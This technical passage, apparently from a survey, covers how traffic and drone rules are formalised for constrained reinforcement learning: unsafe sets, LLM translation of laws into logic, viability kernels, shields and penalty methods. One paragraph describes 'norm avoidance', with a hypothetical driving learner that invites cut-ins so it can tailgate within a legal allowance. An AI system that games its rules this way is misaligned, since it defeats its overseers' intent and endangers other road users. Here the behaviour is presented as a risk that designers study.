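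A clearance condition gives earlier feedback, but the designer has to choose a minimum distance, and the right distance depends on speed. With $d_{\min} = 1$ metre, a car that creeps through a narrow street 90 centimetres from a pedestrian breaks the rule, while one that passes at 40 mph with 110 centimetres to spare complies. The designer could make the required clearance grow with speed, for example $d_{\min} = 0.5 + 0.1v$ metres with $v$ in metres per second. That gives 0.7 metres at 2 m/s and about 2.3 metres at 40 mph. The German overtaking rule, as Esterle and colleagues quote it, mentions only a "sufficient lateral distance", so the designer can't take the constants from it.

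Clearance also does not measure direction. A pedestrian ten metres straight ahead of a car doing 30 mph is well outside any plausible $d_{\min}$, but the car can no longer stop in time. Conversely, both conditions record a breach when someone leans on a parked car. Adding "and the car is moving" to the trigger removes that case, but not the one where someone walks into the side of a slow-moving car.

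### A no-fly zone

Ashton words the drone rule as a ban on flying "in the vicinity of the airport", and "vicinity" needs a number too. For the British cylinder described earlier, the law supplies it: a radius of 3,704 metres and a height of about 610. Let $r$ be the drone's horizontal distance from the centre of the zone, $z$ its height, and $\varepsilon$ the largest likely position error. Then

$$S_{\text{unsafe}} = \{\, s : \text{airborne, no permission},\; r \le 3704 + \varepsilon,\; z \le 610 + \varepsilon \,\}.$$

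The first two words supply the context. Without "airborne", a drone carried to the terminal in a suitcase would break the rule. No sensor can measure permission, so someone has to enter it, along with when it expires.

The variable $z$ is easy to get wrong. Many drones report height above their takeoff point. If the law defines $z$ as height above the aerodrome, a drone launched from a hill 50 metres higher will report a value 50 metres too low. This error shifts every reading the same way, so a margin sized for random sensor noise may not cover it.

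### Rules that depend on the past

The current state alone isn't enough to tell whether a small gap breaches the safe-distance rule, because that also depends on what happened earlier. If another car cuts in and leaves too small a gap, the driver behind has not yet broken the rule. Maierhofer and colleagues give that driver three seconds from the start of the manoeuvre to restore the gap.

As with the stop sign, the designer can add a memory variable, $m$, to the state. It counts the seconds since the last cut-in began and stops at 4, which stands for "more than three, or never". The unsafe set then contains every state in which the gap is too small and $m$ is greater than 3. In this example the car needs a gap of 14 metres and checks once a second:

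| Seconds since the cut-in began | Gap | Memory variable $m$ | Breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 m | 0 | no |
| 1 | 10 m | 1 | no |
| 2 | 12 m | 2 | no |
| 3 | 13 m | 3 | no |
| 4 | 13 m | 4 | yes |

In the last two rows, the cars have the same relative positions and only $m$ differs. The same method works for other rules about time. Bozga and Sifakis include a waiting time in each vehicle's state, measured from when the vehicle's speed fell to zero.

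Timers enlarge the state space faster than the yes-or-no flags described earlier. With one check a second, $m$ has five possible values, which rises to 32 with ten checks a second. The rule applies to every vehicle that might cut in, so a designer who keeps a separate 32-value timer for each of six neighbours multiplies the number of states by $32^6$, or about a billion. A neural network takes the timers as six more input numbers instead of storing a row for each combination, but it still needs training on enough of the combinations to learn what they mean. Liu and colleagues object similarly to including the traffic laws themselves in a learner's state, because the extra dimensions make training harder and the learner needs plenty of data under different laws. Here one timer for the car directly ahead would usually be enough.

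Some rules depend on future events, so a memory variable doesn't help. Maierhofer and colleagues forbid a car from moving into the right-hand lane if a vehicle ahead on the slip road is about to merge. Their formula checks whether that vehicle later merges. A program can check this in a recording by looking ahead, but a car on the road would have to predict it.

### Exceptions and conflicts

Ashton's rule about the solid centre line fits the general formula. The trigger $p$ is the presence of the line, the requirement $q$ is that the whole car stays on its own side, and the exception $e$ is that a stationary vehicle blocks the lane and the other side is clear.

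The words "stationary" and "blocks" leave out why a vehicle has stopped, which can matter. One of the German rules that Zin and colleagues collected forbids a driver to cross the line to pass a vehicle that has stopped only because it is waiting to turn left. For German roads, then, the state has to include information about why the other vehicle has stopped. A flashing indicator is some evidence, and so is a long waiting time. Another rule in the same collection allows drivers to cross the line "only in exceptional cases", but a designer has no list of those cases to work from.

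An exception can also give the learner something to exploit. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes "norm avoidance", in which a learner games its norms much as other learners game their rewards. Under the three-second allowance after a cut-in, a learner that gains from driving close behind others might leave gaps to encourage cars to cut in, then follow each one too closely for three seconds without breaking the rule.

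Two rules can also conflict. Lin and colleagues describe a simulated car approaching traffic lights at 7.7 m/s. At that speed, it could not keep a safe distance, in case the car in front braked suddenly, without breaking the rule against abrupt braking. Their program found no lawful action and stopped the car. Part of the conflict may come from the wording of the braking rule. Maierhofer and colleagues' version allows abrupt braking once the gap is too small, whereas Lin and colleagues allow it only as part of an emergency plan.

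Other conflicts are in the law itself. German law requires drivers to merge alternately where a lane ends, but it also gives traffic on the main carriageway of a motorway the right of way. Esterle and colleagues point out that the regulations do not make the first rule an exception to the second, and that drivers often share the blame after a collision. Somebody has to decide which rule takes priority before a formula can resolve the conflict.

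The usual answer is to rank the rules. Ashton suggests that a learner facing many laws may need such a ranking, and *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) cites a study of overtaking rules in Queensland that used one. In a doctoral thesis, Neufeld sees a deeper problem in the limits of linear temporal logic for reasoning about norms, but still gives a method for deriving formulas in that logic from some systems of norms.

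### Translating rules with language models

This work takes lawyers and logicians a long time, so researchers have tried to automate the translation. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) divides the attempts into three generations: hand-written grammars and patterns, neural networks trained on pairs of sentences and formulas, and large language models. Large language models are now the most common approach and have outperformed earlier neural translators on shared tests.

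In an early test on real traffic law in 2024, Manas and colleagues built a set of 50 rules from German law and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. They gave GPT-4 two worked examples, which included step-by-step reasoning in one condition but not in the other. Zin and colleagues later gave GPT-4.1 their twenty white-line rules and asked for code in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. They compared two prompts that contained 19 examples with a third that had no examples but led the model through four stages: identifying who must do what, describing the road scene, mapping it to logic, and writing the code.

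| Study | Model | Method | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manas and colleagues | GPT-4 | two examples, without reasoning | 44% |
| Manas and colleagues | GPT-4 | two examples, with reasoning | 73% |
| Zin and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 19 examples in semi-formal English | 55% |
| Zin and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 19 examples in ordinary English | 60% |
| Zin and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | four stages, no examples | 75% |

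The two studies used different rules and target languages, so their percentages are not comparable. The gain from step-by-step reasoning in the first study is large. The advantage of the four-stage prompt in the second is much less certain, because it got four rules right that the ordinary-English prompt got wrong and one wrong that the other got right, a difference that could easily be luck. Both models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, which might do considerably better.

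The most common errors in the 2024 study were in handling words like "and", "or" and "if", followed by wrong predicates (the named conditions, such as "is in front of"). A rule that applies "at roundabouts and crossroads" applies at either, but only the GPT models interpreted it that way. Zin and colleagues saw the same confusion in a rule about lanes marked for going straight ahead or turning left. With all three of their prompts, the model missed the link between a narrow lane and the ban on starting to overtake. It also made mistakes with rules about time. "Stop until the light turns green" tended to become a permanent prohibition, partly because Prolog has no built-in way to express "until". The model often handled "unless" correctly, but it did not reliably establish which of two conflicting rules took priority.

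Human experts make similar mistakes. Maierhofer and colleagues' printed definition of unnecessary braking has "implies" where it needs "and", so a car that isn't braking would count as braking unnecessarily. Their software presumably used the correct definition, since about 95% of the recorded vehicles passed. Liu and colleagues swap the standard symbols for "and" and "or", so an ordinary checker given their formula for Beijing's Olympic lanes would report every car without Olympic privileges as breaking the rule, wherever it drove.

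Better tools can catch some of these mistakes. *LTLGuard* (2026) helps small language models by forcing their output to follow the grammar of the logic and by showing them similar examples. Combining the two tended to improve accuracy most. The paper's tests count a formula as correct if it is logically equivalent to the expected one, even if it looks different, so a person still has to write the right formula first.

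A translator cannot recover a number that the law does not contain. When a rule mentioned a safe distance, GPT-4.1 tended to write a condition called `safe_distance` and leave it undefined. Zin and colleagues consider this faithful to the text but of limited use in a working system. A stronger model could propose a figure, but it would be making the same kind of choice as the researchers who picked reaction times of 0.3 seconds and one second.

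A designer could also skip the formula and give the rule to a language model that drives the car. Lin and colleagues tried this by adding three German traffic rules to the instructions for GPT-4o, which ranked possible manoeuvres. Safe manoeuvres came up slightly more often among its first choices. Its choices matched those of human drivers about as often as before, though this is a poor measure of lawfulness because many drivers break the rules. Because the effect was small, Lin and colleagues left the rules out of the instructions and put hand-written formulas into a separate program, which checks each manoeuvre before the car carries it out.

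## Checking that the learner can avoid the forbidden state

A rule can be written correctly as a formula and still be impossible for the learner to keep. If a pedestrian steps out five metres ahead of a car doing 30 mph, the car will hit them whatever the learner does. Before training, a designer therefore needs to know in which states the learner can keep the rule, and how often it will be in states where it can't.

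### What an impossible rule does to training

Suppose a collision has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0. Once the car is certain to hit the pedestrian, braking and accelerating both lead to a cost of 1, so the cost gives the learner no reason to prefer braking. It may even accelerate, because that earns more reward.

The damage spreads to other states through $\lambda$, the price per unit of cost. Many training methods adjust this price automatically, raising it while the average cost is above the limit:

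$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(C - b_c)\}.$$

Here $C$ is the average cost per episode under the current policy and $\alpha$ is a step size. Suppose one training episode in ten starts with an unavoidable collision and the cost limit is zero. Then $C$ never falls below 0.1, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ the penalty for a collision rises by at least 0.05 at every update. After 100,000 updates it is at least 5,000. If a whole trip earns 100 points, a 2% risk of collision then makes it not worth taking. The penalty keeps rising, so eventually the best policy is to stay parked.

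Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, cite this runaway penalty weight as a reason not to penalise learners for unavoidable breaches. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, proved a similar result for methods that set a separate weight in each state. The weight goes to infinity in states where no policy can keep the rule, so they treated a very high weight as a sign that a state is hopeless. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) accepts that some starting states will be hopeless and caps the weight.

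The Lagrange multipliers used to penalise breaches can cause problems even when the learner is able to keep the rule. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that they lag behind changes in the policy and then overshoot, so training swings between too many breaches and too much caution. If a neural network sets the multipliers, a high value in a dangerous state can also raise the multipliers in safe states nearby. This is presumably worse when the multipliers have no upper limit.

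### The viability kernel

Write the rule as $g(s) \le 0$. For a 30 mph limit, $g(s) = v(s) - 30$. Let the next state be $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, \xi_t)$, where the disturbance $\xi_t$ stands for everything the learner does not control, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's next step. Vaskov and colleagues define two sets of starting states:

$$\text{Viab} = \{\, s_0 : \text{for every } \xi_0, \xi_1, \ldots \text{ there are actions } a_0, a_1, \ldots \text{ that keep } g(s_t) \le 0 \text{ at all times} \,\}$$

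$$\text{Viab}^{\mu} = \{\, s_0 : \text{for every } \xi_0, \xi_1, \ldots \text{ the policy } \mu \text{ keeps } g(s_t) \le 0 \text{ at all times} \,\}$$

The first is their viability kernel, which contains every state from which some course of action can still avoid the forbidden state. The second contains the states from which one particular policy avoids it. This set can be much smaller. For example, a policy that only brakes in a straight line fails wherever the car has to swerve. The second set also changes as the policy is trained. In an example from *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it was small after ten iterations and grew as training continued.

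The order of the words in the first definition matters. Because "there are actions" comes after "for every", the actions may depend on disturbances that have not happened yet. Imagine a drone in a narrow gap between two no-fly zones, just before a strong gust from either the east or the west. If the drone's controller knew the direction, it could move upwind in time. It doesn't know, so it may end up in a zone, yet the definition counts the drone's position as viable. A stricter kernel puts the policy first:

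$$K = \{\, s_0 : \text{there is a policy that keeps } g(s_t) \le 0 \text{ at all times, for every } \xi_0, \xi_1, \ldots \,\}$$

This set lies between the other two and is the one that matters for a learner that must act before it knows what will happen.

Exact kernels are hard to compute. Vaskov and colleagues could not calculate one for their simulated rover or tractor-trailer, so they used $\text{Viab}^{\mu}$ for a policy of braking as hard as possible (the rover also steered towards the middle of its track). Half of the rover's test runs and 22% of the tractor-trailer's began outside this set. The trained learners sometimes obeyed the rule in runs where the braking policy broke it, so the set left out some viable states.

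Requiring the rule to hold "for every disturbance" is also too strong when disturbances have no upper limit. If gusts of any strength are possible, however unlikely, no airborne drone is in the kernel. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, therefore require only that some policy obey the rule for $T$ steps with probability at least $1 - \delta$. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the infinite time horizon and requires the probability of a breach to be zero, a condition better suited to systems with bounded noise.

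### Speed, wind and pedestrians

A car can nearly always avoid exceeding a speed limit, because if it starts below the limit it can stay there by not accelerating. The exceptions mostly involve a car that is already going too fast. A simulator may start it at a random speed, or a human driver may hand over control at 40 mph in a 30 mph zone. On ice, a car can also gain speed downhill with its brakes on if the slope is too steep for the tyres to grip.

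A car can also be going too fast when it enters a zone with a lower speed limit. To slow from $v_1$ to $v_2$ with braking $a$, it needs $(v_1^2 - v_2^2)/2a$ of road. For a car crossing from a 30 mph zone in England to a 20 mph zone in Wales, this is about 25 metres with gentle braking at 2 m/s², and about 6 metres with hard braking at 8 m/s². If the map is out of date and the car detects the sign only five metres away, it will break the new limit even if it brakes hard. With a correct map, the designer can make the learner slow down before the border.

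Whether a drone can avoid a forbidden zone depends on the wind. A drone with a top airspeed of 15 m/s can hold its position in a 12 m/s wind, but an 18 m/s wind pushes it back at 3 m/s. If it is 60 metres up and descends at 3 m/s, it takes 20 seconds to land and drifts 60 metres in that time. It is therefore in the kernel only if it is more than 60 metres from the zone, assuming the wind never exceeds 18 m/s and the ground below is clear. The designer has to choose that maximum wind speed, but can at least base it on weather records.

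Pedestrians are harder, because contact depends on another person's decisions as well as the car's speed and position.

### How fast a car can go and still stop

The following calculation is a worked example with round numbers, not a result from a study. A car's brakes begin to act 0.2 seconds after a pedestrian appears 10 metres ahead, and then slow it at 8 m/s². The pedestrian stands still and the car does not steer. At speed $v$, the car covers $0.2v$ metres before braking and $v^2/16$ metres while braking, so it stops in time only if

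$$0.2v + \frac{v^2}{16} \le 10.$$

The highest speed that satisfies this is about 11.1 m/s, or 25 mph. At a lawful 30 mph (13.4 m/s), the car covers 2.7 metres before its brakes act, which leaves 7.3 metres for braking. It hits the pedestrian at $\sqrt{13.4^2 - 2 \times 8 \times 7.3} \approx 7.9$ m/s, or about 18 mph.

With a delay $t_R$, braking $a$ and distance $D$, the condition is $v t_R + v^2/2a \le D$. Solving for $v$ gives

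$$v \le \sqrt{a^2 t_R^2 + 2aD} - a t_R .$$

Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, derive the same formula for a car passing parked vehicles that could hide a child. They assume a delay of one second, partly because a car takes time to reach a new target speed, and braking at 6.5 m/s², which is at the low end for ordinary cars. The two sets of assumptions give quite different limits:

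| Distance at which the pedestrian appears | Highest safe speed with a 0.2 s delay and braking at 8 m/s² | Highest safe speed with a 1 s delay and braking at 6.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 17 mph | 9 mph |
| 10 m | 25 mph | 15 mph |
| 20 m | 37 mph | 24 mph |
| 30 m | 46 mph | 32 mph |

A rule against touching pedestrians therefore implies a speed restriction wherever someone might be hidden. Let $D(s)$ be the distance to the nearest place from which an unseen person could step in front of the car, and let $L$ be the posted limit. To stay in the kernel, the car must satisfy

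$$v(s) \le \min\left\{ L,\; \sqrt{a^2 t_R^2 + 2a\,D(s)} - a t_R \right\}.$$

This applies even when nobody is there. A car that passes a parked van at 30 mph on an empty street hits no one and stays within the speed limit, but it may have been in a state where it could not have avoided a person behind the van. The view limit in the German motorway rule works similarly.

Graubohm and colleagues also check whether a pedestrian could reach the car's path before the car has passed, and they drop the restriction if not. This check helps least in narrow streets. Someone one metre from the lane, walking at 1.6 m/s, reaches it in about 0.6 seconds, which is less than the assumed delay. In their simulation of a large vehicle parked one metre from the car's path, the calculated limit fell below 1 m/s for a short distance.

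The calculation leaves out steering. In a simulation in *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023), a pedestrian came out from between two parked cars. A planner that ignored hidden areas swerved and missed the pedestrian by 0.3 metres, while one that tracked hidden areas stopped and waited. Swerving can prevent a collision when a car is going too fast to stop, but it needs free space to the side.

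### A game against the environment

Designers of shields find the kernel by treating driving as a game between two players. The first player chooses the learner's actions, and the second chooses everything else, including what pedestrians do. The first player wins if the game never enters an unsafe state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which introduced this approach to reinforcement learning, builds the game from the safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. The states from which the first player can guarantee a win form the winning region, which is the kernel $K$ for that model.

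A program can find this region by working backwards. It starts with all the safe states and removes each one from which the environment can force the play into an unsafe state at the next step. It then counts the removed states as unsafe and repeats the process until nothing changes.

Suppose a car is driving on a road divided into cells, and a pedestrian is standing in its lane. The car's speed is the number of cells it moves per step, and it can change speed by one before each move. If the car is one cell away at speed 2, it can slow only to 1, so it hits the pedestrian, and the program removes that state in the first round. If it is three cells away at speed 3, its best move is to slow to 2, which leaves it one cell away at speed 2. The program has already removed that state, so it removes this one in the second round. A car four cells away at speed 3 can stop in time, so the program keeps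 that state.

During use, the shield allows any action that keeps the play in the winning region, whatever the environment does next. According to *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023), the computation needed to build and solve the game grows in proportion to the number of states, so a small grid needs little and a state that includes several road users needs much more. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) describes the standard game, in which the learner's side sees the environment's move before it responds. A real car detects a pedestrian's step slightly late, so its winning region is smaller.

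The region also depends on which moves the environment may make. Suppose a pedestrian may appear in any cell at any moment, including the one just ahead of the car. Then the program removes every state with a speed of 2 or more. States with speed 1 remain only because this crude model lets the car stop at once from that speed. With finer cells and realistic braking, only standing still is safe, so a shield would never let the car move. Even standing still is safe only if the rule excuses a parked car that someone walks into.

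*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the worst-case approach working well. In a small grid world, an opponent chased the learner, and a shield blocked every action that could lead to capture. The learner could then learn to reach its goal without having to learn by trial and error how to escape. The shield could identify the dangerous actions because the opponent could move only as the grid's rules allowed. Real pedestrians don't follow such rules, so designers have to assume limits on how they move.

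### Assumptions about other people

Drivers make such assumptions all the time. In German law, as Graubohm and colleagues describe it, drivers may generally trust adults on the pavement not to run suddenly into the road, unless they show clear signs of impaired judgement. This trust does not extend to children. The IEEE 2846 standard for automated cars stresses the need to consider assumptions about how other road users behave.

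Researchers assume different pedestrian speeds. The hidden pedestrian in *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* walks at 0.84 m/s, about half the speed that Graubohm and colleagues assume. European tests of automated cars use 5 km/h (about 1.4 m/s), but even young children can run twice as fast.

Graubohm and colleagues simulated a car passing about 33 centimetres from three large parked vehicles on a narrow street with a 30 km/h limit. Their extreme case combined slow reactions, black ice and sprinting pedestrians.

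| Assumptions | Lowest calculated speed limit | Average speed | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for hidden people | – | 8.33 m/s | 16.8 s |
| Moderate | 0.46 m/s | 4.82 m/s | 29.1 s |
| Extreme | 0.0064 m/s | 1.84 m/s | 76.0 s |

Even under the moderate assumptions, the car slowed to less than walking pace beside each vehicle. These results are for a difficult case, because roof sensors can often see over smaller cars. But they show that extreme assumptions are useless in practice and that moderate ones still change traffic a great deal.

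Other researchers have looked for a compromise. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) describes a zebra crossing where two automated cars cannot proceed because they predict that the pedestrian could go almost anywhere. Its method uses recorded movements to narrow the predictions according to what the pedestrian is currently doing. *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) proposes a strategy that slows the car according to the risk from imagined "phantom" road users. In simulation, crossing a junction took 1.48 times as long, but the average collision rate fell by a factor of up to 6.14.

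An assumption about pedestrians also limits what the shield guarantees. In the 2017 game, states where the environment has broken the model's assumptions count as wins for the learner's side. This is mathematically reasonable because a shield cannot be expected to handle moves that its designer ruled out. But it means the proof of safety remains valid even if a child runs out faster than the assumed maximum and the car hits them. Broken assumptions can also make a shield too cautious or block useful behaviour, according to *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which proposes detecting them during use and repairing the shield's specification.

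### Learning the boundary

When the state has too many variables for an exact game, a learner can estimate the kernel from experience. Recent methods often use a value function for the worst future breach. If the dynamics are deterministic and the learner acts as well as possible, this value is

$$V(s) = \max\left\{\, g(s),\; \min_a V(f(s,a)) \,\right\}.$$

The worst breach from now on, $V(s)$, is the larger of the present breach and the worst breach that follows the best action. If $V(s) \le 0$, the state is in the kernel. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, train a learner to maximise reward inside the estimated kernel, using only actions that should keep it there. Outside it, the learner ignores reward and tries to minimise the worst breach. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) divides the task the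 same way but learns from recorded data.

Li and colleagues tested their method on two simulated robots with speed limits. Averaged over five training runs, one robot exceeded its limit on 0.0 steps per episode and the other on 0.5. The methods that used a budget were allowed 25 such steps. Li and colleagues also reran the method from *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. On the first robot, it averaged 392 steps over the limit because two of its five runs broke the limit almost constantly. Both methods aim to obey the limit at every step, so that aim alone does not explain why Li and colleagues' method did better. Their estimate of $V$ can also be wrong, and they say it is hard to know by how much.

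With a recovery method, the designer needs to know only part of the kernel. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) assumes that the designer can supply a simple backup policy and a set of states in which that policy is known to be safe. The shield lets the learner act only if the backup policy could then, with high probability, return the system to that set within a fixed number of steps. Otherwise the backup policy takes over.

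Goodall and Belardinelli's tests included two roads with a fixed speed limit. By the end of training, the shielded learner kept to the limit every time. PPO-Lagrangian, a common method that adjusts a penalty for violations, never kept to it on the first road and did so about 7% of the time on the second. Yet the returns were almost the same, at 23.0 with the shield and 22.9 without on the first road, and 23.9 and 24.1 on the second. A learner can therefore break a rule even when it could have kept it with almost no loss of return.

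The shield allowed some breaches early in training, before its model of the system was accurate. On a hopping robot, it intervened at every step, so the backup policy was always in control. The robot never fell, but the constant intervention suggests that the known safe set was too small to be useful.

Eisele and colleagues reduce the early breaches by making the learner avoid states where its model is uncertain as well as states that are unsafe. The permitted region grows as data comes in. On a pole-balancing task and a simulated walking robot, the learner failed during training at most a hundredth as often as it did under established methods. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, learn the boundary from recorded data, without trial and error. They report substantially fewer breaches than with the methods they compared, but their formal guarantee assumes that the learned boundary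 has no errors.

### When no action keeps the rule

One option is to start every training episode well inside the kernel, for example with the car at rest. The learner can then obey the rule, but it gets little practice near the kernel's edge, where mistakes matter most. In the tractor-trailer tests, two methods trained only from a standstill avoided collisions about as often as the best method, which trained from a wider range of speeds, but their collisions were more severe. The starting speeds may not be the whole reason, because the best method also used a different kind of penalty. After a safe start, a pedestrian or a gust can still put the learner outside the kernel.

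Another approach is to assume that other people behave reasonably and to leave cases where they don't out of the rule. Collisions still happen in those cases, so someone has to estimate how often and decide whether that is acceptable. In Responsibility-sensitive safety, a framework from Mobileye, the test is instead whether the car would be to blame for a collision.

A designer can also replace the yes-or-no cost with a measure of severity. In the worked example, braking from 30 mph cuts the impact speed to 18 mph and the car's energy at impact to about a third. A cost that depends on impact speed gives the learner a reason to brake even when it cannot stop in time. Vaskov and colleagues use a similar penalty that grows with the square of the speed. European rules for fully automated vehicles also consider the reduction in speed, requiring the car to lose at least 20 km/h before any collision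 with a pedestrian who crosses from a hidden area. The car in the example loses 19.8 km/h and would narrowly fail. Graubohm and colleagues think the requirement is physically impossible to meet in some cases.

The measure of a breach has to suit the rule. Minimising the worst breach works for a collision but not for a car that starts at 35 mph in a 30 mph zone, because its worst breach is 5 mph whether it slows down at once or carries on at 35. A penalty for each second above the limit gives the learner a reason to slow down.

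Finally, the designer or lawmaker can change the rule. The safe-distance rule already allows three seconds after a cut-in, and a speed rule could allow a similar period after a handover. For pedestrians, a designer could train the learner on the implied speed restriction, since the learner controls its speed, and treat contact as a separate outcome to minimise. If the resulting speeds are too low for ordinary traffic, Graubohm and colleagues see two options: cities can change streets so that people can't step out from hidden places right beside the lane, or the public can accept that some of these collisions will continue. They argue that developers should not make that decision alone.

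## Choosing how strictly the rule binds and training the learner to keep it

Once a designer knows where the learner can keep the rule, they must decide how strictly to impose it. "Never exceed 30 mph" can become a cap on the average time spent speeding, a cap on the share of trips with any speeding, or a ban on speeding at every step. A learner can satisfy one of these conditions and fail another badly. Most established training methods aim to cap the average time spent speeding, which is the furthest of the three from the law.

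### Averages, probabilities and outright bans

Let $N$ be the number of steps that the learner spends in breach during one episode. With a cost of 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, $N$ is the undiscounted total cost. The three conditions are then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[N] \le b_c, \qquad\quad \mathbb{P}_\pi[N \ge 1] \le \delta, \qquad\quad \mathbb{P}_\pi[N \ge 1] = 0.$$

The first allows an average of at most $b_c$ steps in breach. The second limits the probability of any breach in an episode to $\delta$, and the third allows no breach.

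A common choice in benchmarks is a cost limit of 25 in an episode of 1,000 steps, which permits speeding 2.5% of the time. If each step lasted a second, the car could speed for 25 seconds on every 17-minute trip. The average also hides how the breaches fall, as four imaginary policies show:

| Policy | Average steps in breach | Episodes with a breach | Average of 25 or less? | Breach in 5% of episodes or fewer? | No breach? |
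|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds for 25 steps in every episode | 25 | 100% | yes | no | no |
| Speeds for all 1,000 steps in one episode out of 40 | 25 | 2.5% | yes | yes | no |
| Speeds for one step in one episode out of ten | 0.1 | 10% | yes | no | no |
| Never speeds | 0 | 0% | yes | yes | yes |

The second policy would probably worry a traffic officer most, but it passes both looser tests. Wachi and colleagues list another formulation that would rule it out by requiring the total cost to stay within the limit in every episode, not just on average. The first policy would still pass that test.

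The probability condition is hard to train for directly, so researchers often replace it with a stricter condition on the average. The probability of any breach can never exceed the expected number of steps in breach:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi[N \ge 1] \le \mathbb{E}_\pi[N].$$

A designer who wants a breach on at most 1% of trips can therefore set a cost limit of 0.01. This works but can be far too strict. If each breach lasts 1,000 steps, an average cost of 0.01 allows a breach on only one trip in 100,000, rather than the intended one in 100. With a limit of 25, the inequality gives no useful bound, because a probability can never exceed 1.

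When the limit is exactly zero, the first condition becomes the same as the third, because costs cannot be negative and so average zero only if breaches have probability zero. Discounting also stops being a problem, because a breach late in the trip still leaves the discounted sum above zero. *SB-TRPO* bases its training method on this equivalence. It objects to positive limits because they confuse the requirement itself with a setting that helps the algorithm learn. The amount of violation needed for learning ranges from about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks to well below 1 on speed tasks, and would be a poor basis for a legal standard.

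A designer can also turn a cap on a total into a rule about each step by adding the remaining allowance to the state and forbidding any step that would use more than remains. A car allowed 25 seconds of speeding that has already sped for 20 has five left. Wachi and colleagues prove that the two versions are equivalent. The conversion shows why a total is odd as a speed limit, since whether the car may do 35 mph now depends on how much it has sped already.

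Speed limits change along a journey, and one of the formulations allows for this with a threshold $L_t$ for each time step:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi[\, v(s_t) \le L_t \,] = 1 \quad \text{for every step } t.$$

A threshold tied to the time step suits a limit that depends on the clock, such as 20 mph outside a school between 8:30 and 9:15. It works less well at a border. If a car driving from England into Wales is held up at traffic lights, the threshold would change before the car crossed. The map-based limit $L(x(s))$ avoids this because it depends on where the car is. A weaker version of the formula caps only the average speed across trips at each step, so it would accept a car that does 20 mph on half its trips and 40 mph on the other half.

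Stricter conditions usually reduce reward, as Wachi and colleagues point out. Methods based on totals are mostly designed to meet the limit by the end of training, while methods based on single steps are more often designed to meet it during training too. If all the training happens in a simulator, early breaches harm nobody, but a drone that learns in real wind needs a method that meets the limit during training.

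### A penalty that rises while the learner breaks the rule

The Lagrangian method is the usual way to train for a cap on the average. It relies on the self-adjusting price per unit of cost, $\lambda$, from the previous section. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, combine it with PPO, a standard algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. One round of their version, PPO-Lagrangian, goes roughly like this:

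1. The learner acts for 20,000 steps under its current policy.
2. The program works out the average cost per episode and compares it with the limit.
3. If the cost is above the limit, the program raises $\lambda$. If it is below, the program lowers $\lambda$, though never below zero.
4. PPO changes the policy to earn more of $r - \lambda c$, the reward minus the price of the cost.

Suppose a car gains one extra point for each second of speeding. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.5$ per second, speeding still raises its score, but with $\lambda = 1.5$ it doesn't. The penalty rises while the car speeds, until it passes 1. The car then slows down over the next few updates, the penalty drifts back down, and speeding starts to raise the score again. This cycle is one source of the swings between carelessness and caution described in the previous section.

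Ji and colleagues start $\lambda$ at 0.001 and use a learning rate of 0.035 to update it. Their optimiser, Adam, rescales its updates, so $\lambda$ rises by about 0.035 per update whether the learner is 30 steps over the limit or 900, as long as the excess stays steady. $\lambda$ therefore takes nearly 30 updates to reach 1. A higher starting value makes early exploration safer but can stop the learner from completing its task, and a higher learning rate makes $\lambda$ swing more.

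One remedy uses a PID controller, borrowed from engineering, to set the penalty weight from three quantities: the current excess cost, the excess accumulated so far, and how fast the cost is changing. Because the weight responds to a falling cost, it can decrease before the learner becomes too cautious. In Ji and colleagues' tests, this version earned about as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian and spent less of its training far above the limit.

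A zero cost limit causes a different problem. The average cost can never fall below zero, so step 3 never lowers $\lambda$. Any increase from the learner's early violations therefore lasts for the rest of training. *SB-TRPO* gives this as the reason Lagrangian methods with a zero limit depend so heavily on the starting value of $\lambda$.

Another problem with a single penalty is that it may deter speeding on a level street, where the gain is one point per second, but not on a long descent, where the gain is three. State-wise methods such as Zhang and colleagues' set a separate penalty for each state, so that the rule can bind everywhere and not only on average. Li, Kim and Herbert's method, also described earlier, uses no such penalty.

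### Checking the limit at every update

Constrained policy optimisation, or CPO, dates from 2017 and has no price that drifts over many updates. At each update it looks for the best nearby policy that meets the cost limit:

$$\text{maximise } V_r^{\pi} \quad \text{while} \quad V_c^{\pi} \le b_c \quad \text{and} \quad \bar{D}_{\text{KL}}(\pi_k \,\|\, \pi) \le \delta_{\text{KL}} .$$

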